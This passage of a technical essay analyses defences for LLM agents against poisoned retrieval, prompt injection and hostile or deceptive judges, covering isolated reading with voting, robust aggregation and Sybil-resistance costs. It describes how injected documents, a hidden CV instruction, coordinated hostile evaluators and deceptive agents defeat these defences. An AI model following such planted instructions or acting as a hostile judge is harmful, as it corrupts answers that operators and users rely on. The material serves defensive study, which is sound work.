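lead after adding k hostile items = 7 − k

lead after replacing k honest items = 7 − 2k

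A wins as long as its lead is at least one, so it survives six added items or three replaced ones.

| Attack | Votes for A | Votes for B | Lead | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | +7 | 0% |
| 6 items added | 8 | 7 | +1 | 37.5% (6 of 16) |
| 7 items added | 8 | 8 | 0 | 41.2% (7 of 17) |
| 3 items replaced | 5 | 4 | +1 | 30% (3 of 10) |
| 4 items replaced | 4 | 5 | −1 | 40% (4 of 10) |

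In general, a lead of L votes survives L − 1 added items, or any number of replaced items smaller than L/2.

An agent that always reads exactly ten items falls between the two cases, because each hostile item pushes out the lowest-ranked honest item. In this example, A survives three or four hostile items, depending on where the dissenting and silent reviews ranked. RobustRAG's guarantees show the same difference. With Mistral 7B, the guaranteed accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 71% if the attacker could push one passage into the top ten, but 59% if they could rewrite any one of the original ten. For short answers from RealtimeQA, the figures were 38% and 28%, respectively.

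A live agent has no separate tally of honest votes, and the tally it does have may already include hostile ones. The operator can allow for this by subtracting the votes that might have been planted. If the agent reports eight votes to one for A, and up to six of the eight were planted, the honest items still favoured A by at least two to one. The operator can trust that A leads among the honest items unless at least seven hostile items were added.

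All of this assumes the honest readings stay fixed. Xiang and colleagues made the model pick its most probable word every time, so the same passage should give the same reading. If a live agent's readings vary from run to run, a lead of one or two votes offers little protection. Reading items separately also can't help when a single report settles the question, such as whether anyone has reported a leak.

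### Larger groups

A model that reads one passage at a time may miss something that is clear only from two passages together. Reading passages in larger groups gives the model more context, but one hostile item then compromises its whole group. The table shows the worst case for ten items. It assumes that every group would otherwise vote for the same answer and that each hostile item replaces an honest one in a different group.

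| Items per group | Groups | Hostile items the vote survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows an ordinary agent that reads everything at once. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on RealtimeQA, the version of RobustRAG that adds up word probabilities scored seven points below undefended Mistral 7B when it read each passage separately. Reading the passages in groups of three removed that loss and still left some guaranteed accuracy.

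Drawing overlapping groups at random doesn't avoid the problem. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible group of a given size from the retrieved passages and looks for the point around which more than half the groups cluster most tightly. This requires more than half the groups to be free of hostile passages. Ten passages form 45 different pairs, of which 28 are clean if two passages are hostile, but only 21 are clean if three are, which is less than half. With groups of three, two hostile passages are already too many, because only 56 of the 120 groups are clean.

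### Later guarantees rest on more assumptions

PRA-RAG reached 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on one question set with 20% of the passages poisoned. It turns the passages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and passes on a weighted average from one well-supported group, rather than having a model read each passage and vote. It guarantees a limit on how far an attacker can move the combined embedding. This is weaker than RobustRAG's guarantee about the answer, because a small move in the embedding could still change a yes to a no.

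*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) starts as RobustRAG does, by getting a separate answer from each document. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, which takes 45 checks for ten documents. Software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and prefers higher-ranked documents if two sets are equally large. The main model then reads the documents in that set together and writes the answer. The table compares the two methods on GPT-4o-mini, with one injected document among ten. Each figure under attack is the lower of two results, one with the injected document ranked first and one with it ranked last.

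| Defence | RealtimeQA: clean, attacked | Natural Questions: clean, attacked | Biographies: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77, 49 | 66.6, 31.2 | 81.0, 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 71, 68 | 60.4, 57.6 | 61.2, 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76, 70 | 66.0, 59.6 | 80.1, 77.9 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost nothing when there is no attack, and its advantage is largest on biographies, where a list of keywords leaves out most of the documents' content. But its guarantee is proven only when at most a fifth of the documents are hostile and the contradiction checker finds false contradictions between honest answers at a rate below 1/(2m), where m is the number of honest documents. That limit is about 6% with eight honest documents and 0.6% with 80, so the checker has to be more accurate as the pool grows. The checker that Shen and colleagues used was right 70.2% of the time on a test set designed to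 be hard.

The last step is the larger risk, because the main model reads raw text from strangers again. An attacker might write a document that gives the same answer as the others when the model reads it alone, but contains an instruction that applies only when other documents are present. This document would pass the contradiction check. Shen and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that a hostile document's answer will usually contradict the honest ones.

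Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, make a similar trade. They give a separate, smaller model the question, once alone and once with each document, and record how each document changes that model's internal state. The main model then reads together the half of the documents whose effects are most typical. The guarantee holds if fewer than half the documents are hostile and if hostile documents always change the smaller model's state differently from honest ones. With one hostile document in ten, the attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time. With four in ten, still a minority, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. Hostile documents evidently don't always have a distinct effect, and an operator can't easily check whether they will.

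Beurer-Kellner and colleagues allow only two ways to combine the readings. Ordinary software can do it, or a model can do it after the software has checked that every reading has a harmless form, such as a number or a yes or no. RobustRAG's keyword list is less restrictive, but a single hostile passage can't add a new word to it if the threshold is at least two.

### A minority that agrees word for word

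Even a simple vote can go wrong if the software compares answers as text. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) tested agents that save notes from their conversations and use them to answer later users. The 15 test questions were about an invented company's policies, such as the largest expense an employee may approve. In the main test, the agent had ten honest notes and one hostile note stating a false policy. For each question, it drew five random sets of five notes, answered once from each set, and took a vote among the answers.

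Suppose two of the five sets contain the hostile note, and the model answers "The limit is $50,000" for both. For the other three, it says that it doesn't know, but words this differently each time. If the software counts identical texts, the false answer wins with two votes, since each of the others gets only one. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect. Hostile answers tend to match because they all repeat one specific claim, whereas honest answers vary in wording.

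The fix is to have a model label each answer and have the software count the labels. The three honest answers become three votes for "neither correct nor malicious", and the false limit loses three to two. In a single run of the 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the software counted identical texts and 13.3% of the time when it counted labels for the same answers.

That second figure came from only two successes in 15 trials and turned out to be far too low. Over 30 repetitions, or 450 trials, the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time with verdict counting. Sharma did not repeat the text-matching vote at that scale, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is clearly smaller than the first run suggested.

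Random draws explain most of the remaining failures. A draw of five notes from 11 includes the hostile one with probability 5/11, or 45%. If every such draw produces the false answer, the chance that at least three of five draws do so is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 41.5%, with p = 5/11

The measured 37.8% is close to this worst case, so the model accepted the hostile note nearly every time the note appeared in its input. When the agent drew from 20 notes instead of 11, p fell to 25%, the worst case to 10.4%, and the measured rate to 8.0%. With three hostile notes among 13, the measured rate was 92.7%.

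These groups of five are large, and reading the notes one at a time would have limited the hostile one to a single vote. But most of the honest notes didn't address the question. RobustRAG ignores readings that give no answer, so the hostile note's answer would probably have been the only one with a vote. Sharma's method counts a reading without an answer as a vote. This stopped many attacks, but the agent may decline to answer even when one honest note contains the answer. On questions without an attack, the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 85%.

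A live system also needs different labels. Sharma's judge sorted answers into correct, malicious and neither, but an operator rarely knows in advance which answer is malicious. Labeling answers by what they claim, such as the amount of the limit, or making the model choose from a fixed list is safer.

Defences with a guarantee don't always perform better than those without one. Sharma also tested a defence with no guarantee, which answers once with the notes and once without them, and uses the answer without notes if the two differ. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against this defence, compared with 8.0% against the guaranteed method. But a model can't know an invented company's policies without the notes, so this defence would presumably reject many true notes too.

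### What separate reading costs

An agent that reads 1,000 reviews separately makes 1,000 calls instead of one or a few. Response time doesn't rise a thousandfold, because each call is short and the calls can run at the same time. Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.16 to 3.65 times those of an undefended model. Quan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on their own hardware and found a larger gap on Natural Questions, 3.15 seconds per question against 0.49. Sharma's method makes ten calls per question, five to answer and five to judge.

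Losing the connections between items can be more serious. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. In Quan and colleagues' tests with no attack, three small models answered 55% to 57% of these questions correctly with RobustRAG and 71% to 76% without it. The average loss was about 18 points, compared with eight on Natural Questions and one on a third set, MS MARCO. RobustRAG was also easier to attack on HotpotQA, where a planted false answer succeeded 23% to 34% of the time. This is probably because genuine documents that each hold half the answer produce few votes against the false one.

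Reading items separately also hides coordination. A person who reads 40 reviews in a row may notice that they all praise the same "whisper-quiet boil" and arrived on the same evening, but a model that processes one review at a time can't detect either pattern. The operator has to check for such patterns in a separate step, which should be able to remove or merge items but not write any text that reaches the final answer.

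### Which judgments can be split

A judgment splits well into separate readings if the operator can write down, before reading anything, a question that can be answered from each item alone. Examples include whether a review reports a leak, whether a file is an invoice, and how many stars a comment implies. The second half of Consult's work also qualifies, since assigning a response to agreed themes doesn't require the other responses. Drawing up the list of themes has to be done across responses, because a theme only emerges from many of them.

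A ranking task can be split into separate readings if the criteria are fixed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that screens job applications. A model reads each CV in isolation and fills in set fields, such as years of experience and highest degree, and software then ranks the candidates using those fields. An applicant can still lie, or inject an instruction that improves their own entry, but can't lower anyone else's score. A hidden sentence such as "ignore candidates who worked for company X" can't affect other candidates because the model sees only one CV at a time.

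Summarising can be only partly split into separate readings. For product reviews, the same researchers suggest that each reading should tick off fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", which software then adds up. This loses anything that nobody thought to list. If three customers report that a kettle smells of burning plastic and no category covers it, the summary will omit the warning. The operator could add an "other" field, but a person should read its contents, since passing them to the summarising model would expose that model to raw text again. To compare candidates, a model that never sees the CVs can write a sentence with blanks, which software can fill from the separate readings.

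Some questions can be answered only by reading several items together. Suppose one reviewer writes in March that a kettle leaks, and another writes in June that the maker has replaced the faulty seal. Read separately, the reviews count as one vote each way, but together they show that the leak has been fixed. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking questions that span several documents into steps and voting on each. To find out whether a kettle's manufacturer has ever recalled a product, the agent would first vote on who the manufacturer is and then on whether that company has issued a recall. An attacker then needs to win only the least robust of these votes to corrupt the final answer.

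When a question can't be answered at all by reading items separately, the operator can still ask a simpler question that can be. An agent might read all the reviews together to write its report on the kettle, alongside a separate count of how many reviews mention a leak. If the agent reports that leaks are rare but 30% of the reviews mention one, a person should look at the reviews before anyone acts on the report.

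## Combining scores and answers when some judges are hostile

An operator who doesn't trust a single model's verdict can combine scores or answers from several models. In the designs that read items separately, only the items were hostile, but here some of the judges may be too. A judge can be hostile because it followed an instruction in an item, or because a stranger runs it, as on open networks where anyone can offer an agent. A fault can have the same effect, for example when software records a zero for every reply it can't read.

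Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, including lies coordinated with others. In this section, the hostile share is the fraction of judges that are Byzantine, not the fraction of items that are hostile. One hostile item can raise this share from 0% to 100% if every judge reads and obeys it.

### Agreement without a trusted combiner

Suppose three agents have to agree on whether to recommend a kettle. Agent A sends its verdict to B and C, who then compare what they received. B received "recommend", but C claims that A told it "reject". B can't tell whether A sent two different verdicts or C is lying. If C is lying, B should follow A, since A is honest. But if A is hostile and did send C "reject", an honest C would follow A for the same reason. B would then recommend the kettle and C would reject it, so the two honest agents would disagree.

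Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the result that a fully connected group with f hostile participants can guarantee agreement only if it has at least 3f + 1 participants in total. The limit applies to unsigned messages, which let an agent misreport what another agent told it. If A had to sign its verdicts, C could show B the signed "reject" and expose A.

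A trusted combiner also removes the problem. Every judge sends one score to the combiner, so a hostile judge can't tell different judges different things. The combiner can then take a vote or a median, and the limit on the share of hostile judges rises to just under one half.

| Participants | Hostile ones tolerated without a trusted combiner | Hostile ones tolerated with one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
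| 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 |

### LLM agents that try to agree

These limits describe what a correct procedure can achieve, and agents that only follow a prompt can do much worse. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 Qwen3 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. Even with no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with every agent holding the same number, chosen from those they had started with. For the larger of two models, mentioning that hostile agents might exist lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Actual hostile agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely steered the group to a bad number.

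Anand and Pappas tested a filter on 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B. Before each agent saw the others' proposals, software removed the f lowest and the f highest, where f is the assumed number of hostile agents. With two hostile agents and no filter, the honest agents agreed in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed. With the filter, they agreed in every run. The filter also worked when f was set to six and there were fewer hostile agents, so an operator needs only an upper limit on their number.

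However, the hostile agents in this test had no information about the filter and always proposed extreme values, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker could evade it by proposing values within the honest range. Agreement on any number also counted as a success, so the test didn't measure accuracy.

### The geometric median and Krum

If each judge gives several scores, such as one for safety and one for durability, a combiner can treat them as the coordinates of a point. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points:

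geometric median = the z that minimises |z − y₁| + |z − y₂| + … + |z − yₙ|

Krum instead selects one of the judges' own points, the one with the lowest score. If up to f of n judges may be hostile, a point's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 judges. Peva Blanchard and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for distributed training, in which many computers each calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust a model. Some of those computers may send false gradients.

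Suppose five judges rate a kettle out of 10, and at most one is hostile. For each rating, Krum adds up the squared distances to the two nearest other ratings.

| Judge | Safety | Durability | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 226 |

The first four judges average 8 on both scales, and E lowers the average of all five to 6.4. Krum selects A. The geometric median is also exactly at A's point, where the total distance to all five judges is 14.7, compared with 18.3 at the average. Software usually finds the median by starting at the average and repeatedly taking a new average, with each judge weighted by one divided by its distance from the current estimate. The first step raises both scores from 6.4 to 7.3, and later steps approach 8.

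Both rules return the same answer whether E is lying or is the only judge that found a recall notice.

### RoPoLL and the plain average

Panels of LLM judges often just average their scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, analysed this under Huber's mixture model, in which a share α of the scores comes from an arbitrary hostile source. If the hostile scores average μ and the true score is y, the panel's average is off by

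bias = α × (μ − y)

They conclude that this bias is unbounded for any positive α, however large the panel. That is true only if μ can be any number. Their proof moves the hostile score further away as the panel grows, far outside any normal scale. If the combiner rejects scores that are off the scale, the bias is at most α times the range, or two points on a ten-point scale when 20% of the scores are hostile. A two-point error is still serious, and adding judges doesn't reduce it if the hostile share stays the same.

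RoPoLL replaces the average with the geometric median. Its guarantee rests on a lemma by the statistician Stanislav Minsker. If at least a share 1 − α of the judges score within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is no further from the truth than

r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

The multiplier is 1.03 when α is 20%, 1.34 at 40% and 3.6 at 49%, and there is no limit at 50%. In the kettle example, the four agreeing judges are all within 1.41 of A's point, so the geometric median would stay within 1.46 of that point whatever scores E gave.

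RoPoLL's full theorem also accounts for the chance that too few judges score close to the truth, which leaves small panels with almost no guarantee. With three independent judges and α at 30%, the formula guarantees at most about a 6% chance that the bound holds. The version for judges with related errors gives no guarantee for the study's three-judge panels, which have an effective size of about 1.5. The case for using RoPoLL on such panels therefore depends on the experiments.

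Acharya and colleagues ran 13 open models as judges on three benchmarks, formed panels of three, and replaced up to half of the individual scores with false ones. The effect was most dramatic when the false scores were far off the scale. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 4, with 40% of the scores false, the average had a typical error of 4,951 and the geometric median had one of 9.2. Checking that scores were within range would have prevented both errors.

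When the false scores stayed within the scale, the geometric median's largest improvement over the average was much smaller. It came when 30% of the judges' ratings were false and each false score was randomly the lowest or the highest mark. The geometric median then cut the typical error from about 1.45 to 1.18, or 19%. At that rate, at least two of the three judges are hostile on 22% of the items, and no way of combining the scores is reliable on those items. The two methods differed little when the false scores were all zeros or the reverse of the true ones. With no false scores, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's, and usually less than 1% higher. The geometric median therefore gives some protection for little loss of accuracy, but a range check loses even less and prevents the worst failures.

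### When a good estimate picks the wrong winner

A small error in a combined score can reverse a decision. If honest judges give one answer an average probability of 50% and another 49%, an error of one point is enough. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a system where a central server queries models that belong to different organisations. Each model returns a probability for every possible answer, and fewer than half of the models are hostile.

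They prove that a trimmed mean picks the same answer as the honest average if the leading answer's margin is large enough compared with the disagreement among honest models. For 17 models, four of them hostile, their formula guarantees this when the margin is at least about 5.6 standard deviations of the honest probabilities. If the standard deviation is five percentage points, the leading answer must be about 28 points ahead for the guarantee to apply, though a smaller margin might also be enough.

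In one test, 17 small text classifiers, four of them hostile, sorted news stories by topic. Against the most damaging of six attacks, the plain average was right 54.9% of the time, the trimmed mean 55.3% and the geometric median 52.6%. The hostile models could send only valid probabilities, so the robust rules had no absurd values to remove. Dhasade and colleagues also trained a small neural network on simulated attacks and combined it with trimming. This method was right 77.5% of the time, but it needs labelled examples for training and the theorem doesn't cover it.

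DecentLLMs, a system for agents on open blockchain networks, has a similar gap between estimate and decision. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes the system. Worker agents answer a question, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. The system combines the evaluators' scores for each answer using the geometric median, then picks the answer with the highest total. No central party combines the scores, but a broadcast protocol ensures that all evaluators receive the same ones, so an honest majority is supposed to be enough.

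Jo and Park tested the system with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of hostile ones. The hostile evaluators gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a correct answer with six hostile evaluators out of 14 (43%). With seven out of 15, it chose the hostile answer, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. This is probably because the seven hostile score sheets were identical and all pulled towards one point, while the eight honest ones pulled in slightly different directions and partly cancelled out.

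A plain median of the total scores would have ranked the best correct answer above the hostile one. Based on the scores that Jo and Park published, the correct answer would have had a median of 66 out of 100 and the hostile answer 39. Honest evaluators marked the hostile answer down heavily because it also contained an advertisement and altered figures. A more plausible false answer would probably have won with fewer hostile evaluators.

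### Agents that score each other's answers

Some systems have neither a central combiner nor separate evaluators. One earlier method weighted each agent's answer by its self-reported confidence, which a hostile agent can set to 100%. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent instead answers the question, scores its neighbours' answers, and drops up to F of the lowest-scoring ones, provided they score below its own. It then revises its answer using the rest, and the process repeats for several rounds.

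If agents drop too many neighbours, the network can split into groups that no longer influence each other. Lee and colleagues prevent this by requiring that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Seven fully connected agents meet this requirement for F = 3, because the smaller group has at most three members and each of them has at least four neighbours outside it. Two tight groups joined by a single link fail it even for F = 1, since the two agents on that link might drop each other.

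In the strongest test, four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three hostile agents answered questions from a mathematics competition. The honest agents' majority answer was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 10.0% under the method that relied on reported confidence. But each of the four had answered every question correctly before hearing from the others, so the exchange lowered their accuracy by almost seven percentage points. Weaker agents had more to gain from it. On another set of mathematics problems, with one hostile agent in seven, a small Qwen model improved from 43% to 60% on one of the networks.

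Three hostile agents out of seven is more than the Byzantine limit of two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method doesn't guarantee that the agents agree, and an agent can check a mathematical answer for itself. The hostile agents also only repeated a weak model's answers. A persuasive false answer could score well and be kept. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the agents' judgment. Agents reading about an unfamiliar kettle would have much less to check an answer against.

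### One deciding agent that reads every argument

Operators often give all the answers to one more model and let it decide. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this with a deciding agent and five peers, each of which gave an answer and a reason. They varied the number of peers arguing for a wrong answer from zero to five. Most models coped with one or two hostile peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three, a majority. When all five were hostile, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

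A majority vote among the five peers would also have failed with three hostile peers. But the deciding agent was also affected by the capability of the peers' model and the length of their arguments, which a vote ignores. Its accuracy fell further when the three hostile peers ran on a more capable model than its own. A single hostile peer also did more damage when it wrote more. On a set of questions about social bias, expanding that peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by about ten points on questions whose text contained the answer. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B lost three to four points across the set.

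Both effects would disappear if the combiner received only the answers, though it would also miss any good argument from an honest peer. Ko and colleagues ran their main tests on models from 2025 or earlier, but they report that a reasoning model in the deciding role was similarly vulnerable.

The damage can also spread when agents build on each other's drafts. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* reports a test with six agents in three layers, in which Llama 3.1 70B had a win rate of 49.2% on a standard comparison of model answers. Making one agent deceptive lowered the rate to 37.9%, which cancelled out the benefit of using several agents. Defences inspired partly by the old voting process for the Doge of Venice recovered most of the loss.

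### When the outlier is right

The geometric median, Krum and majority voting all rely on most judges clustering near the truth. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, object that an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw information the others didn't. The rules suit distributed training better, since honest computers there usually estimate the same quantity from similar data. Brito and Baquero ran one test in which they split the evidence among specialists that passed their internal states to a coordinator. Removing an essential specialist changed 10 of 21 answers that had been correct.

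Honest judges can also make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges by the effective sample size formula. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

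More capable models may share even more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on one benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

When honest judges share a mistake, an attacker needs fewer hostile ones. Suppose three of nine judges are hostile. If all six honest judges are right, they win the vote six to three. If two of them share a mistake that the hostile judges also support, the wrong answer wins five to four. An attacker can choose which false claim to push, and will do best with one that the models already tend to accept. If all nine judges run on the same model, a review that leads one to a wrong answer will probably do the same to the rest.

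An operator can reduce this dependence by mixing different kinds of judge. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the panel's effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But small models make more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second benchmark, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

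A small set of questions with trusted answers can show how accurate the judges are, which mistakes they share, and which way of combining their answers works best. Hossain and colleagues used such sets to choose a combining rule for eight collections of factual questions, and the procedure picked a plain majority vote every time. More elaborate rules need evidence from the operator's own task. A low average correlation between judges isn't enough to show that a majority vote is reliable, because a few judges who share a weakness can lower the measured correlation while making the vote less reliable.

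Trusted questions don't help much with a specialist who has found something new. The combiner can instead treat the outlier as a reason to investigate. It can ask judge E for the recall notice, check where the document came from, and have the other judges score the kettle again after reading it. If the notice is genuine, their scores should fall toward E's. The extra round takes time and gives a hostile judge a way to show text to the others, so the combiner has to check the document before sharing it.

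### Where the theory applies to text

The guarantees apply directly when each judge returns a number on a fixed scale or a choice from a fixed list, all honest judges answer the same question from the same material, and hostile judges are a minority. The limits on the hostile judges' influence then hold whatever they write, because the combiner never reads their reasoning. The accuracy of the result still depends on the honest judges.

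The same rules apply to free text mostly by analogy. Software can embed written answers and calculate the geometric median of the embeddings, but as with PRA-RAG, the guarantee then covers only the embedding, not the answer. A point halfway between two embeddings may not correspond to any answer. Krum does return an answer that one of the judges wrote, but its choice still depends on distances between embeddings.

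Nobody can derive in advance the breakdown point of a model that reads the arguments and then decides. The operator can only measure how many hostile judges it takes to sway the model, by testing it with more judges, more capable ones, and longer arguments.

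## Keeping the hostile share down before the model reads

An operator can also act before items reach a model or a vote, by making hostile items harder to submit or by removing them from the pool. These measures burden honest people too, and if a measure drives enough of them away, the hostile share can rise. The measures matter mainly when an attack needs many items, since a successful prompt injection needs only one account.

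### The attacker's bill

In the model of added items, an attacker who wants a hostile share of ε must add n × ε/(1 − ε) items to n honest ones. With 10,000 honest items, the attacker needs about 5,900 hostile ones to reach 37%, which is enough to overturn a 79% majority. If the operator accepts only one item per account, the attack costs about 5,900 times the price of an account.

Many websites verify a new account by texting a code to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these verifications. University of Cambridge researchers track the prices on more than 500 platforms, and *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives the averages for the year to July 2025. We can use these to calculate the total cost of the verifications.

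| Country | Price per verification | Cost of 5,900 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| UK | $0.10 | $590 |
| US | $0.26 | $1,500 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $19,000 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $29,000 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo ID. Vendors can sell cheaply elsewhere because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines more generally what each extra identity costs when an attacker shares resources among many identities, and treats this separately from who can obtain an identity at all.

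The actual cost would be higher because some verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. But a few thousand dollars is very little for a company that wants to sway a regulation or a product ranking, and submitting comments through a form that requires no account costs almost nothing.

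### Douceur's argument

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows why a cleverer sign-up procedure can't solve this problem by itself. A system can get information about a stranger from three sources: a trusted authority, its own tests, and claims from other strangers.

Without an authority, the system can test whether two accounts belong to different parties only by setting a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two computational puzzles within a minute. But the puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant's device, so an attacker with the computing power of 1,000 such devices can pose as 1,000 participants. The system also has to test everyone at once, because otherwise an attacker can use the same computer to solve puzzles for any number of accounts, one after another. A review site that accepts new members all year can't test them all at once.

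Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If each newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, an attacker who has five false accounts can use those to vouch for any number of others.

If each hostile party can pose as g participants, a system that tolerates a share φ of hostile identities can tolerate only about a share φ/g of hostile parties. For example, a vote that survives 10% hostile accounts would fail if about one party in 1,000 were hostile and each controlled 100 accounts.

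Systems often rely implicitly on a trusted authority. A site that verifies phone numbers, for example, relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers one party can get. The Cambridge prices show that this offers little protection in some countries.

### Stronger identity checks

A site can require proof that each account belongs to a different person. World ID uses biometrics to tie one credential to one human, while rate-limited versions of Privacy Pass let a site enforce a quota on each user without identifying anyone. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such guarantees hold only if people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. These checks also take up honest people's time and sometimes reduce their privacy. An employee who wants to report a dangerous product may stay silent rather than show an ID, even if the site promises not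 to publish it.

Most identity checks happen once, after which keeping an account takes almost no effort. A site can instead repeat the check. In *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026), every account must regularly complete a timed task that only a person can do. If one person can complete 20 tasks in the time allowed, an attacker needs at least 294 people to keep 5,873 accounts active. But honest users must complete the tasks too, and the defence fails once an AI model can do them. Schmitz and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from bots, no longer do so reliably.

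Requiring accounts to do computational work bothers users less. The design in *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) makes each account finish a new calculation by a shared deadline in every period. One processor core could keep only one account active, compared with about 80,000 when each account only had to send a signed message. An attacker with faster hardware still has an advantage, which follows from Douceur's argument.

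### Limits, fees and waiting periods

A limit on items per account works only as well as the identity check that stops one person from opening many accounts. If the operator allows ten items per account instead of one, the attacker needs a tenth as many accounts, but neither limit stops an attacker who can create unlimited accounts. Some operators limit items per IP address instead, but a household, a university or the customers of a mobile network may share one address, so a strict limit can shut out honest people.

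Everyone has to pay a fee, and honest participants usually pay more in total than the attacker. At $1 per item, an attacker who needs 5,900 items pays $5,900, while the 10,000 honest participants together pay $10,000. If the vote is close enough for a hostile share of 2% to overturn it, the attacker needs only 204 items and pays $204, but the honest participants still pay $10,000. The fee therefore gives the least protection when the margin is small. If it drives away half the honest participants, the attacker needs only half as many items.

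A waiting period for new accounts has a similar weakness. Attackers can get around it by registering months ahead or buying older accounts, but it delays genuine reports from customers who sign up because something has just gone wrong, such as a new kettle catching fire.

Governments have nevertheless often used measures like these, which Schmitz and colleagues call friction. In their dataset of 84 possible cases of flooding, governments responded explicitly in 56%, mostly with narrow or non-binding steps such as guidance on using AI. They added friction in 14 cases and made small changes to the service's design in 13. The table gives examples and their likely drawbacks.

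| Response | Example | Likely cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Australia considered reintroducing fees for freedom-of-information requests | Deters people with less money |
| Blocking | Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a consultation by IP address | Shuts out others who share the address |
| Dismissal in batches | Authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed consultation responses in bulk | Silences real people who sent similar text |
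| Limits on intermediaries | The Netherlands stopped firms from collecting fees on some objections to property valuations | Leaves some people with valid objections without help |
| Redesign | South Korea introduced a service for checking whether case numbers are genuine | Adds little burden, but larger redesigns can take years |
| Automated screening | Brazil used AI to improve detection of fake medical certificates | Can delay a genuine claim after a false alarm |

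Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to stop most floods, based on earlier surges in demand, but they did not measure how well any of these responses worked. They also warn that friction may not deter organised attackers, who can budget for a fee that makes an ordinary applicant give up. They recommend adding digital identity to the most exposed services, which would let governments enforce limits per person automatically. Digital identity could also make applying easier by filling in details the government already has. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of it, though its quality varies widely.

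### Weighting by source

An operator can accept items from every account but give more weight to accounts with a good record. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises research on the drawbacks of this approach. If people can abandon a bad reputation by opening a new account, a site has to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones. For example, the first customers to report that a new kettle leaks may well be first-time reviewers, whose warnings would count least.

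Giving each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace avoids this problem, but the site then needs a way to stop people from getting a second one.

No reputation score that treats all accounts alike is immune to Sybil attacks, because false accounts can recommend each other. Some scores that start from accounts the operator already trusts are immune. Other methods spread trust from known honest accounts through social connections, assuming that false accounts have few links to real people. Attacks at the edges of the network can defeat these methods, and honest newcomers are likely to be at the edges too.

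### How much a filter removes

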